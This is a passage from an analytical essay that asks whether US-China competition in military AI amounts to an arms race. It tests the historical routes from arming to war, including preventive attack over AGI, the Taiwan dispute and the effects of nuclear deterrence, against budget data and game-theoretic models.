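The placebo is imperfect because friends can arm against the same third country. Germany and Poland both arm with Russia in mind, and Britain might invest in AI partly because it worries about China. Their growth would then partly reflect rivalry, and subtracting it would remove some of the rivalry the coder is trying to detect. So if friendly pairs also pass a measure, that measure can't establish an arms race between the United States and China, but it doesn't rule one out.

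### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, starts from Wallace's definition of an arms race, which is stricter than the threshold that later studies used. Wallace requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, caused by military competition between them rather than by domestic factors. The states must also be comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year, and growth in a race at more than 10%, sometimes 20% to 25%.

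Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on strength and linked policies, but he thinks they fail the one on spending, mainly citing the 0.7% figure. Adding private investment would raise the total but weaken the case for calling it an arms race, since most of that investment isn't in weapons. He argues that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Britain and Germany both more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, and their military power grew as a result, but this was industrialization rather than an arms race.

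He prefers to speak of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. He thinks that such a dilemma can be dangerous without being an arms race, and that talk of a race could itself lead governments to skimp on testing.

His spending comparison needs updating. The $58.5 billion in the 2027 request is about 4% of the $1.5 trillion total, almost six times the share he found. That would be growth of about 42% a year from $5 billion in 2020, well above Wallace's figures for a race. But excluding the $46 billion for government-owned computing leaves $12.5 billion, which is only about 1% of the regular budget and lowers growth since 2020 to 14% a year. Both growth rates are too high, because the 2020 figure covers only research and development while the 2027 figure includes command systems.

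The update also shows a gap in the original argument. Wallace's definition is about growth, and spending that makes up a small share of the budget can still grow quickly. In 2021 it was fair to say that AI wasn't driving up military spending as a whole, but the 0.7% share didn't show that military AI spending was growing at a normal pace.

Most of the evidence for the other side comes from official documents from 2026. In the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, Hurst, the department's acting comptroller, justified a 42% budget increase by saying that adversaries were "rapidly advancing capabilities across every warfighting domain". He listed AI and data infrastructure among the president's priorities. Together, the budget increase, these priorities and Hegseth's plan for an "AI-first" military are hard to describe as routine modernization.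 Kempkey and colleagues go further, calling arms race dynamics "already observable" and also citing the spread of battle-tested AI tools.

But AI is a minor part of the increase. Even if all $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy were new money, it would be less than a quarter of the roughly $450 billion that the administration wants to add. The rest would buy things like munitions, ships, aircraft and missile defence. If Congress passes the whole request, the United States will be arming very quickly, but mostly with kinds of weapons that were already familiar to researchers in 1979.

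The two sides in this debate disagree less than their language suggests. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, but that a race in military uses could take place within it. The evidence so far roughly supports this view. The American half of a race in military AI is becoming plausible. The Chinese half may exist too, but published budgets do not reveal it, and growth in both halves would still not show that either country is responding to the other.

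### Evidence that each side is reacting

Richardson's coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival, and China's total military spending shows little sign of such a reaction. According to SIPRI, China spent 1.7% of its GDP on its military in 2025, the same as its average from 2016 to 2024. Tian and colleagues observe that this spending had grown largely in line with the economy over the previous decade. If China set its military budget in response to US spending, the share would be expected to vary more as US spending rose and fell. China also has its own timetable for modernizing its forces, which it plans to finish by 2035.

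This evidence is limited because a government can respond to a rival by moving money from soldiers' pay to weapons, or from tanks to AI, while its total spending stays on trend. China's growing spending on equipment would fit either such a response or a long-planned modernization equally well.

Recent changes in US spending also have other causes. Aid to Ukraine explains much of the change between 2024 and 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats the money is meant to address. It also cites low munitions stocks, slow purchasing and years of budgets that lagged behind inflation.

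Statements like these are weak evidence on their own, because an official who wants a larger budget has good reason to mention a dangerous rival whether or not the rival prompted the request. A document that ties a particular programme to a particular Chinese system is stronger evidence, especially if its authors didn't write it to persuade a legislature.

With good yearly data, one could look for a reaction directly. Let $\Delta a_t$ be the growth of one state's military AI effort in year $t$, $\Delta b_{t-1}$ the rival's growth the year before, and $\Delta w_t$ the average growth in friendly countries. Then

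$$\Delta a_t = \alpha + k\,\Delta b_{t-1} + \delta\,\Delta w_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The term $\delta\,\Delta w_t$ controls for the technology boom, and $k$ shows whether the state does more after its rival has done more. A second equation with the two states swapped gives $l$. Ten years of data give nine year-to-year changes, and the lag leaves eight to estimate three coefficients. An estimate from so few observations would be nearly useless, even if China published the figures.

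A coder will therefore have to rely on particular decisions. The most convincing would be a state's change of plan soon after news about its rival, with spending that neither profit nor an earlier plan explains. Greece's order of a battleship after the Ottoman orders is one example. The proposed $46 billion for government-owned computing may be another, since a commercial boom doesn't by itself give an army a reason to own data centres. But the Pentagon might want its own computers for secrecy or reliability even if China had no AI industry. To count the proposal as a reaction, a coder would want records showing that a Chinese advance changed the amount or the date.

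A test of whether one government is reacting to another should use what the first believed at the time, even if better estimates came later. In 2021 Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress that the Russian and Chinese budgets would exceed America's "if all the cards are put on the table". Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham think such claims are badly wrong. If the claims still influenced American budgets, the United States was reacting to China, and a test that used only the corrected figures could miss it.

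An arms race requires each side to react to the other, so evidence from one country isn't enough. China announced its 7% defence budget increase in March 2026, a month before the Pentagon presented its request, so the first Chinese budget that could be a response is the one announced in March 2027. A jump well above 7%, with the new money going to computing and autonomous weapons, would be the first sign in the published totals that China is responding to the US. Another 7% increase would be evidence against a race in overall spending, though China could still be shifting money towards AI within the total.

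## Checking whether the routes from arming to war exist in AI competition

Even if an arms race in AI never appears in budget data, the competition could still lead to war for the same reasons that earlier races did. Political scientists have proposed four main routes from arming to war: growing hostility, fear of a first strike, an expected shift in power, and uncertainty about which side is stronger. They have also proposed that arming can make war less likely through deterrence.

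Much of the recent debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND points out that two things must happen before a race for AGI causes a war. The race must make leaders more interested in using force, and they must then decide that force is worth the risk, so a race can increase their interest in force without leading to war.

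No war has followed an AI race, so nobody can test these routes against outcomes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that even the narrower question of how AI in nuclear systems affects stability is too new for an empirical answer. For now, we can only check whether the conditions that start each route are present and work out what evidence would show that the route was operating.

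### Races in numbers and races in quality

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished arms races in numbers, in which states build more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which they try to build better ones. He thought races in numbers were more likely to end in war because they take more and more of each country's money and manpower, and a government may come to prefer war to spending more every year. In a race in quality, each new generation of weapons makes the last one obsolete, which gives the state that was behind a new chance to catch up.

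Vally Koubi studied races in military technology in 1999, but *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) still found no standard way to model them. Most research has focused on quantity rather than technology. The COW measures do too, so they can miss the change when an army replaces its weapons with better ones at the same price.

AI competition is mainly a race in quality, although buying chips and building data centres is partly a race in numbers. The historical findings are therefore less direct evidence about AI than they first appear. They are still relevant, because few arms races were purely about quality or purely about numbers. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships nearly obsolete, and Germany then competed with Britain to build more of the new type.

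Huntington's reassuring argument depends on each new generation giving the trailing state a fresh start. That may not happen in AI, because AI systems help build their successors, so an early lead could grow. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of this are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. If the lead grows, a race in quality could shift power further and faster than most races in numbers did.

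### Growing hostility and stronger hardliners

The steps-to-war account starts with a dispute that neither state will drop. Each tries to get its way by arming, finding allies or making threats. The other takes this as proof of hostility and responds with the same kinds of measures. In both countries, the people who warned against compromise seem to have been right. They gain influence, so the next crisis begins with less trust and fewer officials who want to settle it.

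Vasquez and Paul Senese tested this account in a book on militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. They found that the likelihood of war rose significantly as territorial disputes, alliances, rivalry and arms races combined. The pattern fits the account but doesn't confirm its middle step, because dispute data don't record whose views were prevailing inside each government.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply intertwined and often identical in function. A cautious Chinese official, for example, may therefore assume that a new American data centre is for military use.

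Hardliners on AI also have allies outside government. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, head of the AI developer Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing "geopolitical rivals". Meta could profit from such a policy and, unlike any shipyard before 1914, can offer its government a product that most of the public also uses. In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

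But such talk has not ruled out agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which Horowitz takes as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. American hostility to China also has causes older than AI, such as trade and Taiwan. The clearest sign that AI itself is having an effect would therefore be governments cancelling talks, or replacing officials who favour restraint, soon after news of a rival's AI advance and with no other quarrel to explain it. The starting conditions are present in the United States, but there is much less evidence about Chinese politics.

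### Fear of a first strike

In a crisis, each side may believe that whoever attacks first will gain a large advantage. If one side puts its forces on alert as a precaution and the other interprets the alert as preparation for an attack, both may prefer attacking immediately to waiting to be attacked, even though both would rather have peace.

Real advantages of this kind are very rare, according to 2018 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, but states often believe they exist. Arms race datasets can't show whether such a belief influenced states, because they record how fast spending grew. The same money can buy bombers parked in the open, which tempt an attacker, or missiles in deep shelters, which don't.

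AI could create a first-strike advantage in conventional war. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects it to make conventional missiles better targeted and enemy military networks easier to break into. A state that could disable its opponent's command systems in the first hour of a war would have a strong reason to strike first.

But Fearon also thinks hacking could calm a crisis. If both sides fear that intruders have entered their networks, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work, so starting one is riskier. His argument assumes that the two sides are about equally exposed and know it. Rendall and colleagues, however, worry about a government that enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems.

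False beliefs about what AI can do may matter more than what it can actually do, as such beliefs did in the past. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does. During such a period, a government might overrate its own AI, which would make an attack look promising, and also its rival's, which would make waiting look dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also warns that fast systems can leave people less time to find out that an alarm was false.

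The clearest warning would be a change in military procedures, such as giving commanders authority to fire without approval from the capital, or keeping forces on high alert because AI had shortened the time to respond. Spreading aircraft over more bases would reduce the danger, even if the new bases made the military budget grow faster.

### An expected shift in power

A state that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war, fighting while it still has a good chance of winning. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* distinguishes this from preemptive war, in which a state attacks to gain the advantage of striking first. Once power has shifted, the two states will usually settle because war is destructive. The risk of war is greater before the shift, when the declining state can foresee how bad that settlement will be for it.

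In 1995 Fearon explained that a commitment problem keeps the two states from agreeing on better terms in advance. The rising state would promise to be generous later to avoid a war now, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise, and it will have every reason to demand more once it is stronger.

Suppose two states share an income of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The stronger one would win a war 60% of the time, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost the stronger state 15. War now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to it. After one year, its rival's new technology will reduce its chance of winning to 30%. To keep the peace, the rival can offer at most the whole first year's income of 10. After that, the declining state can expect about 30% of the remaining 90, or 27. Peace is therefore worth at most 37 to that state, so it prefers to fight.

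If the rival would also lose 15 by fighting, it can expect only 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 from war. A permanent split of 55 to 45 would leave both states better off than war would, but neither would believe the split was permanent.

The result changes easily when the assumptions do.

| Assumption | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | The declining state prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 37 | War |
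| War costs 30 instead of 15 | 30 | 37 | Peace |
| There is only a 50% chance that power will shift | 45 | 50.5 | Peace |
| As in the row above, but war will come later anyway | 45 | 35.5 | War |

A leader who thinks war is avoidable would have to be at least 70% sure of the power shift before attacking, while one who thinks war is coming anyway would need to be only about 15% sure.

This route has good historical support. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders launched a disastrous war because the alternative looked desperate. In 1914, Greek leaders explored an attack before the new Ottoman battleships arrived. But the COW measures are a poor guide to this route. If both states' forces grow by 10% a year, a researcher records a mutual buildup even though the balance between them hasn't changed. The measures also don't capture leaders' expectations about what would happen next, which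 drive preventive wars.

### Preventive attack over advanced AI

Some analysts fear that a government might attack its rival's AI industry before the rival produced AGI or superintelligence. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push a government to do this. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes four conditions from a revised version: the character of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival appears. Three of them correspond to changes in the table above, which leaves out only the chance that an attack fails to stop the shift.

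The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one. The usual worry is nearly the reverse, that the country that is behind will panic. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI would already have seen what AGI could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. If so, and if the United States gets AGI first, it would be the more likely attacker.

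The case for taking preventive attack seriously rests on what leaders might believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that China would act, starting from the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

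But it's unclear how many leaders hold such beliefs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume, rather than argue, that states understand the military importance of superintelligence, because they want to show that the case for racing fails on its own terms. Their argument therefore isn't evidence of what Chinese or American leaders think. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Their article also quotes President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which shows that AI has his attention, but not that he believes avoiding a loss would be worth a war.

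Other critics doubt that the shift in power would be so large. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a capable enemy adapts, as both armies in Ukraine did by using jamming and nets once drones became important. Even a perfect planner would often have to gamble, as Germany did in 1940 when it risked encirclement by sending its main attack on France through the Ardennes. Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely unless leaders accept exaggerated claims about it. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design still requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions, which gives the other side time to respond.

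An attack might also fail to stop the programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against a proposal that states should deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to start one.

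China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that its leaders might follow closely behind, steal what they can, and count on using the technology better than the Americans do. In that case espionage would help them, but an attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

The doubts about feasibility are the hardest to answer, since they apply even if leaders believe everything enthusiasts say about AGI. They mainly weaken the case for large attacks. In the example above, a strike that only delayed the shift by two years would let the declining state keep 6 a year instead of 3 for those two years, a gain of 6. That is too little to justify a war that would lose it 15, but it could justify sabotage that took little effort and that the victim couldn't trace. Mueller lists chip factories, power lines, AI models and researchers among the possible targets. An untraceable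 attack on any of them would probably never appear in the COW dispute file, although open retaliation could appear there.

Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one try to acquire a new weapon. The strong state's estimate of how soon the weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming. For AI, rapid investment alone would therefore be weak evidence of coming war. It would be more alarming if a government named a level of AI that its rival must not reach and believed that the rival was months away from it.

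### Uncertainty about relative strength

Two governments may also fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each gives itself a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would do each of them damage worth 5. Each expects 55 from fighting and will refuse less, but no division of 100 gives both of them 55. If the damage to each were 15 instead, both would accept 45, and they could make a deal.

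Secret arming can contribute to this kind of disagreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Andrew Kydd's model, states that others see as weak tend to arm secretly to get better terms. In Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's model, states hide their strength even when this makes war more likely.

But an arms race can also reveal information. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) describes work by Kydd and others on whether a state that arms shows its rival how much war would harm it or how much it wants territory. In *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, Rider makes the related argument that racing is so wasteful that states should prefer to settle first. He therefore treats races as a product of uncertainty and a way to reduce it. His data fit this idea, because races were most likely in territorial rivalries and early in new leaders' tenure, when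 others know least about them.

If Rider is right, uncertainty may cause both arms races and wars, and racing may help remove the uncertainty. That would make racing look more dangerous than it is. But his evidence is about when races begin, and doesn't show that governments judge each other's strength more accurately afterwards.

AI is poorly suited to demonstrating a state's strength because, as Sarah Kreps observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, much of the progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters. Some AI weapons also lose their value when a state reveals them. If a government reveals a way into its rival's networks, for example, the rival can close it, whereas a missile shown in a parade can still be used later.

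Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before AGI arrives, and that moving through it quickly could be safer. This holds only if rivals can follow each other's progress, for instance by tracking published tests, computing power and energy use. She admits that a state which discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Neither can cite an earlier AGI race as evidence, but Kreps's argument depends on openness that two rivals in a hurry have little reason to offer.

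Openness has its own risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each gives up some performance, $k$, for every bit of safety it adds, and its chance of winning the race is

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 in performance gives a 62% chance of winning if $m$ is 1, and over 99% if $m$ is 10. When the states learn each other's strength, those that are far apart in strength relax, while those that are close neglect safety to win. Public information makes the race safer overall than private information, except when $m$ is high. The danger in this model is an accident rather than a war. A government deciding whether to disclose its AI progress would have to consider both risks.

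One could look for this route in the two governments' estimates of the military balance. If Washington and Beijing each became more confident of winning a war as their AI improved, uncertainty about the balance would be raising the risk of war. If their estimates moved closer together after a public demonstration or a new model, the race would be revealing information, as Kydd and Rider suggest.

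### Deterrence

Arming can also keep the peace, if a state's rival can see the new forces and concludes that an attack would fail. Fearon worked out when this happens. Two equal states repeatedly choose whether to build another unit of arms and whether to attack, and an attacker wins if it has at least $m$ times as many units as the defender. They stop building at the first level, $a$, at which one extra unit would no longer be enough for a successful attack:

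$$\frac{a+1}{a} < m, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \frac{1}{m-1}$$

The states stop at two units each if an attacker needs twice the defender's forces, but go on to 11 each if 1.1 times is enough. So a long race can lead to a stable peace rather than war. In a fuller version of the model, though, the states may fight at the start if reaching that level would cost too much. If one state builds faster than the other, a risk of war may appear only in later rounds.

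The historical record gives this mechanism only modest support, since arms races between rivals went with more disputes and wars on average, not fewer.

AI has two opposing effects in the model. Weisiger and Fearon both expect it to help defenders, because troops crossing open ground would face better surveillance and faster fire. That would raise $m$ and let the race end sooner. But AI progress is easy to hide. If a state can add $s$ units before its rival reacts, by the same reasoning the forces must exceed $s/(m-1)$. When $m$ is 1.5, hiding five units instead of one raises this threshold from 2 to 10.

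Fearon's model also assumes that weapons never wear out. A state that has built enough battleships can stop for a while, but an AI system may be obsolete within a year, so the two states might never reach a level at which they can safely stop. Obsolescence seems a more serious obstacle to applying the model than secrecy, since better intelligence gathering wouldn't remove it.

States can also deter attacks on AI itself. Mueller's first suggestion is to hide, harden and duplicate the most important facilities, so that an attack would achieve little. The defender has to pay for this in advance, and the attacker can still attack whatever is left exposed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

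Successful deterrence should leave some evidence, though not much. For example, military AI spending might level off in both countries without a treaty, or researchers might find records of a government dropping a planned operation because of its rival's new systems. Continued peace alone would be weak evidence of deterrence, because most pairs of states are at peace in most years anyway.

### Taiwan

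These routes are most likely to occur together over Taiwan. China claims the island, and the United States arms it and might defend it. Territorial disputes are the strongest risk factor for war in the steps-to-war research, and Rider found that arms races are most likely in territorial rivalries. Most of the other conditions that Vasquez and Senese studied are also present, although the United States has had no defence treaty with Taiwan since 1980.

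Taiwan differs from the typical territorial dispute in the historical cases because the rival claims belong to Beijing and Taipei, not to Beijing and Washington. Americans may care less about Taiwan than states usually care about land they claim, in which case the historical findings would overstate the danger. But China and the United States have no other dispute in which a local fight could so easily draw in both militaries.

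A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Dependence on these chips could also restrain both sides, because a war would probably stop production and hurt everyone who relies on it. The fewer of these chips China can buy, the weaker that restraint on China becomes, because it would lose less if production stopped, and American AI would be set back more compared with its own. China would be less certain to benefit from capturing the factories, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

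An expected shift in power could encourage a state to attack early or to wait. Chinese leaders would have a reason to attack Taiwan early if they thought that AI-guided drones and missiles would soon make it much harder to invade. They would have a reason to wait if they thought that AI would eventually help them disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war, which Fearon considers possible. He thinks that AI will probably favour defenders on the whole, which would make Taiwan safer in the long run but would lead a determined attacker who expected this to hurry.

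If a war over Taiwan broke out during an AI race, it would be hard to say that the race had caused it. China's claim to the island is decades older than the AI competition, and Mueller notes that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry for ordinary military reasons. AI would more clearly be contributing to the dispute if Chinese or American leaders began to tie a deadline for Taiwan to the supply of chips or the arrival of AGI.

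## Allowing for nuclear deterrence

The United States and China can each destroy cities in the other country, which few of the pairs of states behind the arms race findings could do. In Miller's newer data, 21% of confrontations after a buildup became wars, against 8% of the others, but those figures combine cases from before and after the arrival of nuclear weapons. Researchers who split the record at 1945 find a strong link between buildups and war before that year and a weak link or none afterward.

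Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but many other things changed at the same time. The cause matters for the AI contest because only some of the conditions that may have kept the peace between the US and the Soviet Union also hold between the US and China.

### Buildups before and after 1945

The early tables could not show whether buildups were dangerous in themselves or just common in disputes that were dangerous for other reasons. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, therefore used a statistical model of escalation that accounted for several other conditions, including the issue in dispute, the two states' earlier disputes, the balance of power between them, the burden of military spending on each, and nuclear weapons. Buildups remained strongly and positively related to war.

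A control for nuclear weapons shows whether disputes are less likely to become wars when such weapons are present, but it doesn't by itself show whether they make a buildup less dangerous. Sample examined that question in work published in 2000. According to a 2017 encyclopedia article by David Mitchell and Jeffrey Pickering, she found that arms races made both disputes and their escalation more likely, but only before the end of the Second World War. She then added a variable for nuclear weapons and found that the probability of war during a mutual buildup fell to 0.05 when they were present.

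That 5% alone does not show how far nuclear weapons offset a buildup. Judging that takes two more predictions from the same model, one for the same dispute without nuclear weapons and one for nuclear-armed states without a buildup. If the second were 2%, for example, a buildup would still more than double the risk. The 5% is also not directly comparable with the 8% of disputes without any buildup that became wars in Sample's 1997 table, because the 8% is a raw share, while a model's prediction depends on the values chosen for its other variables.

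*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the research from major powers to all militarized disputes, grouping them into disputes between two major powers, between two minor powers, and between one of each (mixed disputes). Over the whole period, buildups raised the chance of escalation in major-power and minor-power disputes but not in mixed ones. After the Second World War, Sample found no pattern of escalation among major powers, and the patterns in minor-power and mixed disputes had changed substantially.

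*Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez 2005) tested the whole steps-to-war account, of which arming is only one part. The data fully supported it for 1816–1945 but only partly for 1946–92. In the later period, the probability of war at first rose with the number of earlier disputes and then fell, a change directly relevant to established rivals. Senese and Vasquez attribute the fall to states turning their confrontations into rituals that stop short of war.

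The study by Rider, Findley and Diehl found arms races most dangerous in rivalries with six or more past disputes. If nuclear-armed rivals do ritualize their disputes, that finding may apply less to the United States and China than their long record of confrontations suggests.

Senese and Vasquez kept the division by era in their 2008 book and added the years after the Cold War. In a review, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev noted that the book linked arms races and alliances to war, at least before the Cold War. He wished they had asked directly whether arming causes war or whether states arm because they expect to have to fight.

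His question also suggests another explanation for the change after 1945. Before then, a sudden rise in military spending may often have meant that a government was preparing for a particular war. During the Cold War, both blocs spent heavily every year to be ready for an attack that never came. If so, a buildup became a poorer sign of coming war, even if weapons were as dangerous as before.

### Other explanations for the long peace

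The best-known case against crediting nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war is political scientist John Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). Mueller argued that the bomb could have prevented such a war only if one would otherwise have happened, and he saw several reasons to doubt that it would have.

The Second World War killed some 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. That memory alone can't explain why no third world war followed, since the First World War was also appalling and didn't prevent the second. Mueller argued that only the two big winners of the second could have started a third, and that both were broadly satisfied with what they held. He added that Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest.

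He also thought a long conventional war was frightening enough. During the Second World War, the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier while fighting on two fronts, so Stalin knew what the American economy could do. Even if his army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the Americans from mobilizing and wearing it down, as they had worn down Japan.

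Other scholars point to the two alliance blocs, which made clear what each superpower would defend and let it restrain its allies, or to a growing norm against taking territory by force. Sample's results give these explanations some support. Most minor states have no nuclear weapons, so their own arsenals can't explain why the pattern of escalation in their disputes also changed after 1945. The blocs or the norm might explain it, but so might the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, if the superpowers held their clients back for fear of being dragged in.

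The Korean War, the only war between major powers since 1945, is also hard to reconcile with the simple view that nuclear weapons prevent such wars. China entered it in 1950 and fought the United States for almost three years, although the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none. Any protection nuclear weapons give seems to depend on who has them and what is at stake.

For the AI contest, it helps to ask whether each of these conditions still holds.

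| Proposed cause of the long peace | US and Soviet Union | US and China now |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Yes, from about the 1960s | Yes |
| Leaders remember a world war | Yes | No |
| Both are satisfied with existing borders | Mostly, in Europe | Doubtful, because of Taiwan |
| The United States could outproduce an attacker | Yes | Doubtful, given China's industry |
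| Alliances mark what each side will defend | Yes, in Europe | Partly, but not for Taiwan |
| A norm against conquest | Growing | Under strain since Russia invaded Ukraine |

Nearly every explanation other than nuclear deterrence for the peace between the Cold War superpowers applies less strongly to the United States and China. The record since 1945 is a fair guide to this pair if nuclear weapons kept the peace, but it makes the pair look safer than it is if peace depended mostly on Mueller's conditions.

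Trade, however, may make disputes between the United States and China less likely. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) studied pairs of nuclear-armed states and found fewer disputes where the less dependent partner relied more on trade with the other. The United States trades a great deal with China, whereas it traded very little with the Soviet Union, although the American and Chinese governments are trying to depend on each other less.

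### Why a regression cannot settle the question

Researchers would normally test whether nuclear weapons change the effect of a buildup by adding an interaction to a regression. In the usual form,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 BN$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a dispute becomes a war, $B$ is 1 after a mutual buildup and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is 1 if both states have nuclear weapons and 0 otherwise. The effect of a buildup is $\beta_1$ when $N = 0$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ when $N = 1$, so $\beta_3$ measures how much the effect changes when both states have nuclear weapons.

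Estimating that sum requires wars between nuclear-armed states, and there are almost none. If there are none, moving $\beta_2$ further towards minus infinity always improves the fit, and almost any value of $\beta_3$ then fits equally well. Statisticians call this separation. Some methods force a finite estimate, but that estimate comes largely from the method's assumptions.

Kroenig and Trager had the same problem with their control variables. They left out alliances because one value of that variable perfectly predicted the outcome. They also left out major-power status because it overlaps so closely with having nuclear weapons that a model can't separate their effects.

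Nuclear-armed states have fought so few wars that whether a single clash is coded as a war can decide the result. Suppose a dataset has 60 disputes between such states, 20 of them after a mutual buildup.

| Disputes coded as wars | War after a buildup | War without one | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| One, after a buildup | 5% | 0% | Infinite |
| One, without a buildup | 0% | 2.5% | 0 |
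| One of each | 5% | 2.5% | 2 |

Two conflicts might count as wars between nuclear-armed states. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over islands and other disputed ground on their border. The COW list of wars leaves these clashes out, but it includes the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Estimates of the Pakistani dead vary widely, so a rule like Miller's, which uses the lowest estimate of deaths, is more likely to exclude Kargil than one that uses the highest. A study that ends in 1992 or 1993, as several of these do, can't include it.

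Even if Kargil counts as a war, researchers must still decide whether an arms buildup came before it. India and Pakistan's most alarming preparations were nuclear tests, which would barely show up in figures for military spending and personnel.

The data provide slightly more evidence on the simpler question of whether disputes between nuclear-armed states escalate less often. Kroenig and Trager count 46 such disputes from 1950 to 1992. At the 8% rate that Sample found for disputes without a buildup, about four of them should have become wars. If none did, the chance of that result at that rate is about 2%. If the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969 count as a war, the chance of at most one war is about 9%. Many of the disputes also involve the same few governments, so they provide less information than 46 independent cases would. Nuclear-armed states probably do escalate less, but counting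 the 1969 clashes as a war weakens the evidence from fairly strong to suggestive.

For the same reason, Sample's finding of no pattern among major powers after 1945 doesn't show that buildups had become harmless. With almost no wars, there could hardly be a pattern. In the transport formula, the US and China fall in the row for two nuclear states, which is nearly empty.

### More disputes under a stable nuclear balance

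Strategists call a nuclear balance stable when neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Since the 1950s some have worried that such stability makes conventional war more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both governments are confident that a conventional fight will stay conventional, they have less reason to avoid one. During the Cold War this reasoning led some Americans to fear that a secure Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe.

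Kroenig and Trager built a model of the argument. Let $p$ be a state's chance of winning a conventional war, $c$ its cost of fighting one, $b$ its chance of winning a nuclear war if it strikes first, and $c^n$ a much larger cost that it pays to the extent that its strike fails. Victory is worth 1. Once fighting has begun, the state keeps it conventional only if

$$p - c > b - c^n(1-b)$$

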